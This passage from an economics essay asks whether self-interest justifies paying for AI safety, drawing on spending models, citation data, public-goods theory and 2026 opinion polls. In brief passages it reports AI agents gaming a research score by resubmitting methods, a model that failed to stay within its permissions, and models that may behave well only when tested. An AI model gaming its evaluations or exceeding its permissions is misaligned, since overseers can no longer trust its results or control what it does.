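4. A separate program scored the result, and the agents used the scores to try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

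**share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)**

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a test closes half the gap to 100%. Every fault had at least three tests, and a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

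For all ten faults, the agents' leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method than the best human one for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the chips, while one researcher's method cost up to $1,200.

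Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven, because the agents could learn from their failures while the researchers had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck made it look somewhat better than it was. The study covered only faults that a test can already measure.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to automate because some questions have no reliable test. An AI doing this research could produce a convincing answer with a serious mistake that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues caught their AI agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. People may therefore keep jobs designing tests and checking results for longer than jobs improving a score.

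Good ideas may not protect a researcher, though. Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human idea to start from, and those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. A 22-year-old can still reasonably enter the field, since a fellowship takes only a few months, but a five-year plan to become an expert in raising benchmark scores is risky.

### Do safety papers get more attention?

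AI safety offers researchers many unsolved problems, and some are inexpensive to study. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, a student can download a small model, change one part of it and watch how its answers change. Safety also offers theoretical problems, such as working out when people can justifiably trust a system that knows more than they do.

AI safety research has attracted a lot of competition, and a paper no longer stands out because it is about safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It counted nine safety papers in 2019 (0.3% of the total) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with one of the three conferences still to come that year. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The two counts cover different conferences and use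 different definitions of safety, but both show very fast growth after 2023.

Citations are a common measure of academic success. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, found that AI safety articles published from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations on average, compared with 16 for all AI articles. ETO defined safety very broadly. In its *The state of global AI safety research*, from a year earlier, the averages were 33 and 16.

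Authors at American institutions wrote a larger share of safety articles than of AI articles in general, and their work gets more citations than average whatever its subject. Switching to safety therefore won't necessarily raise a researcher's citations by 75%. The table gives a fairer comparison, between articles from the same country or employer. It covers 2019 to 2024 and uses ETO's *AI safety* and the matching figures for all AI research.

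| Country or employer of at least one author | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | +59% |
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | +42% |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | +11% |
| Amazon | 59.0 | 44.7 | +32% |
| Tsinghua University | 56.5 | 52.4 | +8% |
| Microsoft | 99.7 | 104.7 | −5% |
| Meta | 70.5 | 112.2 | −37% |

Safety articles from all three countries are cited more, but the advantage is much less consistent across companies. Of the nine companies that appear in both of ETO's lists, four had more citations for safety articles and five had fewer. This suggests that much of the national advantage comes from who writes about safety and where they work.

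However, one highly cited paper can distort a single employer's citation average. A paper with 10,000 citations would add about 81 to the average for Meta's 124 safety articles, but only about 6 to the average for its 1,746 AI articles. Safety articles also tend to be newer, so other researchers have had less time to cite them, and the averages may understate any real advantage.

For a research record, working at a leading company seems to matter more than the choice of subject. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the universities. These companies can hire well-known researchers and study models that outsiders can't examine, so a student who moves into safety at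 an ordinary university shouldn't expect as many citations.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that papers introducing a new safety test were less influential on average than other papers on language model safety. But among papers about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, those with new tests did better on some measures.

A fellowship can at least help someone publish for the first time. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* reports that more than 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers. A first paper is a clearer benefit than a few extra citations, particularly for someone applying for a doctorate.

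### How alignment made chatbots useful

Alignment can turn a company's impressive model into one that people will pay to use. Early language models learned only to continue text. If someone asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to explain the moon landing to a child, it might reply with a list of similar requests, because such lists appear on the internet.

In 2022, OpenAI researchers described how they had trained InstructGPT to follow instructions. People wrote examples of good answers, then ranked several of the model's answers. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would like, and rewarded InstructGPT for producing those.

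People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training that turned GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used similar methods for ChatGPT later in 2022.

Businesses that buy AI benefit from alignment too. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle 1,000 orders a month, and each mistake costs $50. An agent that gets 1% of orders wrong costs the shop $500 a month in mistakes, and one that gets 0.2% wrong costs $100. The better agent is therefore worth up to $400 a month more to the shop. But the shop has no reason to pay for alignment research, since it can free ride on other people's.

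Interpretability could help a company find out why its model made a mistake, or check whether the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications might pay for a reliable explanation of each refusal. But there is less evidence that interpretability increases sales than there is for training on human feedback.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Poor alignment can also keep a finished model off the market. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

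Suppose, using invented figures, that the model would have brought in an extra $300 million a month. A three-month delay would have cost OpenAI $900 million, so it would have gained by spending anything less than that on alignment work that prevented the delay. The real loss could be much smaller, because OpenAI could keep selling its earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI might also have lost more by releasing a product that broke into its customers' systems than by delaying it.

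The financial incentive worked here only because OpenAI tested the model and acted on the results. A company that tested less carefully would have collected the $300 million a month, at least until something went wrong. Profit therefore encourages alignment most when customers would quickly notice a failure, and much less when the failure is rare, slow to appear or harmful mainly to people who aren't customers.

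### Does the market neglect the rest of safety?

If companies mostly pay for safety work that improves their products, the work that would do most to keep a person alive may get less money. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested part of this worry in *Safetywashing* by checking which safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. They ranked 26 chat models by their results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated how closely that ranking correlated with the models' ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

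| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −28% to −43% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

A company that builds a more capable model will probably score better on the first row without doing any extra safety work. It can then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They add that researchers applying for grants face a similar temptation. The last two rows are more worrying, because more capable models tended to be worse at resisting jailbreaks and to know more that could help someone build a weapon.

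InstructGPT's success belongs largely in the first row, because it made the product more useful to everyone, including criminals.

However, the correlations don't show which safety work is profitable. Companies pay to block jailbreaks, which greater capability doesn't prevent, because a scandal or a lawsuit could cost them more. The study also used models from 2024 and earlier, and developers may since have broken the link between a model's knowledge and its danger by filtering what it will answer.

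Strauss and colleagues looked more directly at what companies publish and found that their research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. A parent worried about a companion chatbot, or a patient worried about bad medical advice, would want more research on such problems.

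Profit probably isn't the only cause, since the figure for universities, which don't sell chatbots, was just 6%. Outside researchers can't easily study how people use a product when its maker keeps the records. Companies may also do such work without publishing it. The sample ends in March 2025, before many of the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

Other counts also show gaps. At the four machine-learning conferences where most safety papers appear, *Whose Safety?* found 30 papers about race among 3,307 on safety or ethics. The three-conference count found 657 papers on interpretability but only nine on control (limiting the harm a system could do even if it were misaligned) and three on biological risk. Part of this difference arises because much safety work appears in reports and blog posts instead of at conferences, and because researchers have good reason not to publish details about biological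 weapons.

*Brainrot* (2026) blames companies' financial interests for the neglect of addiction and loss of skills, but it says its list of causes is based heavily on its authors' own perceptions. The evidence that some risks get little published attention is stronger than the evidence that profit is the reason. A selfish person can't assume that the market will pay for the safety work they most need.

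### Employees who own shares

Many AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which can give even a safety researcher a financial reason to oppose caution. Suppose delaying a new model would reduce the value of an employee's $2 million of shares by 10%, a loss of $200,000. If the employee values avoiding death at $10 million, the delay is worth supporting only if it cuts their own risk of death by more than 2 percentage points. The saver in the earlier example, who lost $4,000 to a safety law, needed a reduction of only 0.04 percentage points.

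An employee who values the lives of a partner and two children as much as their own needs a risk reduction of only half a percentage point to justify the delay. The delay might also protect the employee's shares. If it makes an accident that would leave them worthless 10 percentage points less likely, the financial benefit alone covers the cost of the delay.

Stock options can encourage more risk than shares do. An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so its owner gains if the share price rises but loses nothing more if it collapses. Suppose an employee has the right to buy at $100. A hasty release has an even chance of taking the share price to $150 or $50, while a careful release takes it to $110 for certain. The careful release is better for shareholders, because the share price after a hasty one would average only $100. But the option is worth $25 on average after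 a hasty release and $10 after a careful one.

Managers may face the same temptation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that their incentives probably favour short-term revenue over long-term safety.

Shares can also discourage people from speaking publicly. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, had refused to sign, although he said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the agreements.

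Kokotajlo's refusal and the warnings that current employees gave Palisade Research show that some people will risk a fortune to speak. It is much harder to know how many others kept quiet, or whether they did so because of money, loyalty or honest disagreement about the danger.

An employee can reduce the conflict of interest by selling shares whenever the company allows it and putting the money in a broad fund. Someone at the UK AI Security Institute receives no company shares, which avoids most of the conflict, but they probably earn less than they would at a leading AI company.

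## If one person changes almost nothing, what does self-interest recommend?

Most people will never work in AI safety or hold share options in an AI company. Their main benefit from safer AI is a lower chance of dying in a catastrophe, which they share with everyone else alive. This is why safety spending can be a good bargain for a country but not for a citizen who pays alone, as the first section showed.

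### What everyone together should pay

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than annual US economic output per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses this figure to work out how much a country should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. He gives no weight to future generations, so the answer depends only on what people would pay for their own survival.

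In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. After about ten years a catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen, and it is less likely the more they have spent. They should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. The best level of spending then depends on three factors:

**safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

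- **Effectiveness** is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more. Jones suggests at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%.
- **Risk** is the chance of catastrophe, which he sets at 1% over two decades.
- **Value of life** is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

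Multiplying them gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. In the model, consumption equals GDP (a country's total output), so Jones reports this as 1.8% of GDP.

In dollars, 1.8% of $56,000 is about $1,000 per person. If everyone already pays $1,000, raising that by 1% costs each person $10 and lowers everyone's risk by one in a million, which is worth $10. Any further spending would cost more than it was worth.

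Jones became slightly more cautious about this result. In a January 2025 draft, he called spending at least 1.8% "likely optimal", but by March he wrote only that it "could be optimal".

In his full model, spending becomes less effective as it grows. In the baseline case, the risk starts at 1% and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would cut it to 0.75%. The model's best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

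Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. On average, the best share of GDP to spend was 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

### Do the numbers hold up?

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year is hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. Over ten years, the spending adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or roughly $134,000 per person. In return, each person's risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model calculates the fall in risk from all ten years of spending but compares only one year's cost with the value of a life. Counting all ten years of cost would make the best level of spending in the baseline case zero.

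The case for spending a lot therefore depends on the money being more effective than Jones's baseline assumes. Shulman and Thornley assume that the $400 billion package described in the first section would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over ten years, which is about 30 times as much protection per dollar as in Jones's baseline. Americans already alive would receive about $517 billion of the benefits, which is more than the package would cost.

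Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 points by imagining a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them, and their best guess is five in 1,000. Nobody can test this judgement. If the true figure were below about 0.6 in 1,000, the package would cost Americans more than it was worth.

AI is also a small part of the package, at up to $10 billion for safety and governance out of about $320 billion in Shulman and Thornley's listed costs. But a small budget is easier to justify. Divided among 330 million Americans, $10 billion is about $30 each, so, like the smoke alarm, it would be worth paying for if it lowered each person's chance of death by 3 in a million.

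Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and suggests that AI could justify a similar effort. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, replies that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first, whereas a country that prevents human extinction protects every other country equally.

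She thinks asteroids are a better comparison. By her rough estimate, American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones's method would give. Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not do this work, so public opposition doesn't explain the low spending. People may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. Her estimate depends on guesses about how much the spending reduced the risk, but it is good evidence that governments don't automatically spend as much as these calculations would justify.

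Chevalier also asks whether society values preventing extinction at the sum of all the individual lives, as does Lashkari in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. The question matters to a government, but not to a selfish person, who would be dead whether or not anybody else survived.

Lashkari's other objection matters more to a selfish person. Jones treats safety as something people can buy separately, but most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast it develops. If safety means delay, a selfish person may die before some cures arrive. The economist Joshua Gans goes further and argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. His first claim is too strong, since researchers can already reduce some faults in today's models without slowing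 development, but nobody knows whether such methods would work on a superintelligence.

Even with these doubts, current spending looks low. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times article, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. The estimate comes from grant databases, so it may miss much of what AI companies spend. In slides from August 2025, Jones described spending $100 billion a year as easy to justify.

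### A $1,000 gift

None of this gives one person a reason to pay, because Jones's formula describes a decision made for everybody at once. If just one American spends the extra $10 in his example, that person gets only three-millionths of a cent's worth of safety.

A larger gift shows the same thing. Suppose $1,000 given to AI safety lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in ten billion. If the giver values their own life at $10 million, they gain

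**$10,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = $0.001**

or a tenth of a cent. But the gift also protects about 8 billion other people. If we value their lives at $1 million each, because most of them are much poorer than the average American, the total benefit is $800,000. The gift is a bargain for the world and a waste of money for the giver.

All these inputs are assumptions, and the first is the most doubtful. It would be right if a year of spending at the 2024 level lowered the risk by one in 100,000 and every dollar contributed equally to that reduction. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

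| How much $1,000 lowers the risk | Worth to the giver | Worth to 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 cents | $800,000 |
| 1 in 400 billion (Shulman and Thornley's package) | 0.0025 cents | $20,000 |
| 1 in 12 trillion (Jones's baseline) | 0.00008 cents | $650 |

The third row overstates the gift's value, because it treats Shulman and Thornley's catastrophe as killing everyone and ignores the discount they apply to future benefits. In the bottom row, the gift is worth less than $1,000 even to the whole world combined.

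The gift would repay the giver only if it lowered the risk by one in 10,000, a million times more than we assumed. If the total risk is 1%, a hundred such gifts, costing $100,000 in all, would eliminate it, and somebody would surely have paid that already. Even a giver who values three relatives' lives as highly as their own gains only 0.4 cents from the gift under our original assumption.

### Public goods and free riding

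In economics, a public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. Street lighting is one example, and a lower risk of extinction is a very pure one, since it can't be limited to the people who contributed. A selfish person will therefore try to free ride.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. For example, workers in a large industry might not join a union even if they would all gain from a strong one. Each worker gets the higher wage whether or not they pay dues, and one worker's dues hardly affect the union's strength. Similarly, everyone could want safer AI and still contribute nothing towards it.

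Olson described several ways to overcome this problem. A group can compel its members to pay, as governments do with taxes. It can offer contributors something that others don't get, such as insurance for union members. Small groups also do better, especially if one member gains so much that it is willing to pay the whole cost.

The last of these could apply to countries, though not to citizens. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the United States would gain more than it spent even if it paid for the whole package alone. Asteroid defence already works somewhat like this. Chevalier finds that the American and European space agencies pay for nearly all of it, although an asteroid could hit any country.

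But some measures are too expensive for any single country. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 points, which would be worthwhile only if several countries shared the bill. Chevalier also warns that countries face more temptation with AI than with asteroids. If the United States restricted its own AI companies, another country could not only free ride but also speed up its own AI development, which could undo some of the protection.

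### Why do people vote?

If free riding were the whole story, hardly anyone would vote. Anthony Downs drew attention to this problem in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). A selfish person should vote only if

**chance that the vote decides the election × personal gain from winning > cost of voting**

Suppose the chance that one vote decides an election is 1 in 50 million, and the voter would be $1,000 better off if their candidate won. The vote is worth two-thousandths of a cent to them, much less than the half-hour it takes. Millions of people vote anyway, which is known as the paradox of voting.

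Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan's *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) offers a solution that depends on people caring about others. If the better candidate would make each of 330 million citizens $1,000 better off, a vote with a 1-in-50-million chance of deciding the election is worth $6,600 to them in total. A voter who cares about a stranger's dollar a hundredth as much as their own would still value the vote at $66.

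The size of the country hardly matters to a voter who cares about everyone's benefit. In a country ten times as large, a vote is about a tenth as likely to be decisive, but ten times as many people benefit if it is. Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008) explains that the voter's personal benefit doesn't grow with the population, so a purely selfish voter has less reason to vote in a bigger country.

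The same reasoning applies to the $1,000 gift. If the one-in-ten-billion assumption is right, the gift is worth making for anyone who values a stranger's dollar at more than about an 800th of their own. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the giver would have to value it at a 20th. Either way, the reason to give comes from caring about strangers, so it isn't self-interested.

Edlin and colleagues also explain why turnout doesn't collapse. If fewer people vote, each remaining vote is more likely to decide the result, which gives some people a reason to return. AI safety may work similarly, because when few people contribute, the cheapest and most useful projects are still unfunded. But to be worthwhile for a selfish giver, the next $1,000 would have to be a million times more effective than we assumed, and neglect is unlikely to make that much difference.

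The theory fits surveys in which people say they vote for the good of the country, but this doesn't prove that they make the calculation. Some people vote out of duty or habit, or because they enjoy it. Those motives could lead people to support AI safety too.

### When each does best for himself and all do worse

The philosopher Derek Parfit collected cases of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each soldier in a battle may be safer if he runs away, but if they all run, more die than if they had all stood firm. Each fisherman catches more by fishing harder, but when they all do, the stock collapses and they all catch less.

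Paying for safety works the same way. Shulman and Thornley's package has a cost of $1,200 and a benefit of $1,960 per American. The table uses these figures to show one citizen's net gain, leaving out the tiny effect of that citizen's own payment.

| | Everyone else pays | Nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| This citizen pays | +$760 | −$1,200 |
| This citizen doesn't pay | +$1,960 | $0 |

The citizen is $1,200 better off not paying, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, no one gains anything, when each could have gained $760.

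Parfit did not think that selfishness refutes itself, even though the group does badly when its members are selfish. Self-interest is a theory about how each person can make their own life go as well as possible, not about what groups should do, and the citizen who refuses to pay does achieve that aim.

Caring about one's family doesn't remove the problem. Parfit described cases in which each parent can either give their own child a small benefit or give other people's children larger ones. If every parent favors their own child, every child ends up worse off. For example, if a million families each spend $1,000 on masks and other supplies for an engineered pandemic, their children may be less safe than if the families had put the same $1 billion into a common fund for detecting outbreaks early. But a parent who gives $1,000 to the fund while the others don't leaves their own child without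 a mask. Parfit thought this was a more serious problem for common-sense morality than for self-interest, because morality is supposed to be something we can all follow together.

### Making everyone pay

A tax avoids the dilemma by removing the option in the bottom row of the table. If the choice is between everyone paying $1,200 and nobody paying, a selfish citizen who accepts Shulman and Thornley's figures should want everyone to pay. That citizen can refuse to donate and still support the tax without hypocrisy, because only the tax also collects everyone else's money.

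Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that run AI and using the money for safety research. This would also make AI companies pay for some of the danger they create. But somebody who puts the risk at 1 in 10 million would still lose by paying $1,200 in tax, just as they would by giving it away.

A voluntary alternative is a pledge that takes effect only if enough others sign it. This removes the risk of paying $1,200 for nothing, shown in the right-hand column of the table. But if the pledge needs 100 million signatures, a selfish person will hope that 100 million other people sign instead. If it needs everyone's signature, one refusal stops it from taking effect. Laws work better because they don't need each person's consent.

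A law also needs supporters, and campaigning for one is itself a public good. Shulman and Thornley write that "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest", because the campaigner bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. They expect people who care about others to do this work, in which case a selfish person can enjoy the result without campaigning.

### Cheap acts, pleasure and standing

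An act that takes almost no effort needs only a tiny benefit to be worthwhile. Emailing a legislator might take ten minutes, which the sender values at $5. The email is worth sending only if it lowers the sender's chance of death by at least 1 in 2 million. Suppose, very optimistically, that it has a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting a law passed that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000. The email is then worth 10 cents to the sender, or 40 cents if they value three relatives' lives as much as their own. Both amounts are less than $5, so the email takes too long to be worth sending out of self-interest.

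Self-interest does recommend a slightly helpful act that requires no sacrifice. Someone already in the polling booth loses nothing by choosing the candidate with the better AI policy if the candidates are otherwise equally good for them. If that candidate would also raise the voter's taxes by $500, the voter has to weigh the taxes against the reduction in risk. The ballot's tiny chance of deciding the election doesn't change this comparison, because it applies equally to both. At $10 million per life, the safer candidate is the better selfish choice if their AI policy cuts the voter's risk of death by more than 1 in 20,000.

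People can also enjoy taking part. Someone who would rather spend an evening at a meeting about AI policy than at home gains from going even if the meeting achieves nothing. The meetings are then a hobby, like singing in a choir, except that the enjoyment may depend on believing the cause is important. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist seems to have had a reason of this sort. He compared AI safety to climate change, which one person can also barely affect, but said working on one of the world's most pressing problems appealed to his sense of virtue. Whether that counts as self-interest depends on whether he wanted the satisfaction or thought the work was right.

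Social standing is a more plainly selfish reward. A student may win friends by running an AI safety group, and a philanthropist may like to see their name on an institute. These are examples of Olson's separate rewards for contributors, and they can be large enough to justify real effort. But they reward work that looks impressive, which may not be the work that lowers the risk. They also disappear if the cause goes out of fashion.

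### People with unusual leverage

A few people can change the risk by much more than one in ten billion. A legislator might have a one-in-ten chance of casting the deciding vote on a law that would cut the risk of extinction by one in 1,000. Voting for the law would then lower the legislator's own risk by one in 10,000, which is worth $1,000 to them. That is a selfish reason to vote for it, but the prospect of losing their seat over the vote would easily outweigh it.

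Laboratory staff are in a similar position. An engineer who can fix a dangerous fault during working hours gives up nothing, so almost any reduction in risk makes the fix worthwhile. But if reporting the fault against a manager's wishes brings a 10% chance of losing a job worth $500,000 to the engineer, the expected loss is $50,000. To be worthwhile, reporting would then have to lower the engineer's own chance of death by half a percentage point, which very few people could achieve alone.

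People with great influence can also have strong reasons to take the risk. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes somebody deciding whether to release a model that they think has a 1% chance of being a threat to humanity. Cancelling the project would badly damage their career. On the values used above, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to that person, so a selfish developer who would lose $1 million by cancelling should go ahead, even though cancelling would be worth $80 trillion to the world.

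Competition reduces the developer's incentive further. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, cancelling removes only a fifth of the risk and is worth $20,000. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each company reasons that slowing down alone won't prevent a disaster and that it might be more careful than its competitors. Every company can believe it is the more careful one, although this can't be true of all of them.

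Large donors have no better selfish case for giving than anyone else, even if they can reduce the risk more. If $1,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion, $100 million lowers it by at most one in 100,000, which is worth $100 to a donor who values their life at $10 million. Even to a billionaire who values their own life at $10 billion, the gift would be worth only $100,000, a thousandth of what it cost. A selfish person can benefit from using the influence that comes with a job they already have, but buying influence through donations costs them more than it is worth to them.

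### Lowering your own exposure

There is no free-rider problem when only the people who take a precaution benefit from it. A smoke alarm protects the people in one house, and a family that checks a suspicious call by calling back on a number it already knows protects its own savings. These precautions reduce one household's share of the world's risk without changing the total.

Suppose a person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in an AI-assisted pandemic that most people survive, and that spending $500 on masks and stored food cuts this risk by 5%, or 1 in 20,000. That reduction is worth $500 to them, so they break even. Giving the same $500 to AI safety would be worth a twentieth of a cent to them on our earlier assumption. The supplies are therefore worth a million times more to the buyer, even though the gift might do far more good overall.

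More drastic precautions rarely pass the test. Moving from a city to a remote farm might improve a person's odds in some disasters, but if it costs them $20,000 a year in lost wages and companionship, it must reduce their chance of death by 1 in 500 every year to be worthwhile. That is more than the total yearly risk of death for a typical 30-year-old. A person who wants to live longer would usually do better to treat high blood pressure or stop smoking, both of which cost less than moving.

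A well-stocked cellar protects its owner only in disasters that leave survivors, and no private precaution works against a catastrophe that kills everyone. The owner may still feel safer than they are and lose interest in the laws and taxes that could lower the risk of such a catastrophe, which would be a mistake even for a selfish person.

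## Do people with more at stake care more about AI safety?

Most Americans say they worry about AI, but it is less clear whether people who personally have more to lose worry more. Many polls in 2026 asked about AI, on topics ranging from electricity bills to human extinction.

In a survey from 22 to 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited, though Pew worded the question slightly differently. In the June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

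Ipsos (2026) polled 4,531 adults for Reuters from 3 to 8 June. Of these, 53% were concerned that AI "will put me or someone in my household out of work", including 27% who were very concerned.

Few people want to stop AI. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most wanted to slow its development, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down unless China slowed down too.

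ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. Two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording. In a September Politico poll, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

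### Harm to oneself and harm to society

More people expect AI to harm society than expect it to harm them personally. The first row of the table comes from another Pew survey, which *Polls* (2026) describes.

| Poll | Society or other people | Oneself or one's household |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, published June 2026 | 40% expect a negative effect | 31% expect a negative effect |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | 75% worry that AI will eliminate jobs in some professions | 53% worry that someone at home will lose their job |
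| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 57% say AI is bad | 49% say AI is bad |

The gap in the second row makes sense because AI could eliminate a few professions without affecting most households. The gaps in the other two rows may exist because people are optimistic about themselves, or because they find chatbots useful but dislike chatbots' effects on everyone else.

Optimism about oneself is probably only part of the explanation. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults. It found that 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% thought it was that risky for the average American. So people seem to expect some harms to society, perhaps to politics or culture, that won't affect an ordinary person much.

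Fear is also a poor measure of what people have to lose. In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, AI's harm to politics ranked third and its harm to the economy seventh, according to *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* (Tangermann, 2026). Both ranked above the death of a loved one, though hardly anyone would give up a parent's life for a healthier political system.

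### Who worries most?

If people worried about AI in proportion to their own stake, the young would worry most. A 25-year-old can expect more than three times as many further years of life as a 70-year-old, and has a whole career of wages ahead. The table shows the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

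| Age | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 39% | 55% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 47% | 51% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 56% | 47% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 59% | 59% | 63% |

In Pew's 2024 survey, the oldest group was the most concerned, 20 percentage points above the youngest. Yet many older people have no wages to lose, and an 80-year-old has the strongest selfish reason to want advanced medicine soon. Older people do have more savings for scammers to steal, but Pew asked about AI in daily life generally, so the survey doesn't show what worried them.

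Young people's concern then rose by 16 points in two years. Their remaining years of life barely changed in that time, so the rise must have another cause. Jobs are a plausible cause, since the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% over the same period, and employers were hiring fewer beginners in some occupations. But people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect fewer jobs, while their concern fell by 9 points.

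People whose work is more exposed to AI don't necessarily feel more threatened by it. Language models are best at the kind of work graduates do, yet the fear that someone at home would lose their job was about equally common at every level of education, according to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work*. In a separate survey, Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) found that nearly half of workers with a degree thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with no more than a high-school education. Graduates may be right, because AI can make some exposed jobs easier without replacing anyone.

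Political party made more difference than education in the June poll. Among Democrats, 61% feared that someone in their household would lose their job, compared with 47% of Republicans. In October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Extinction would kill members of both parties, so this 16-point gap must come from what they believe about AI rather than what they have at stake. Those beliefs may depend partly on whom they trust. President Trump, for example, has called warnings about AI a "hoax". However, CBS News found that views in its poll did not closely follow party or age.

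### Data centres next door

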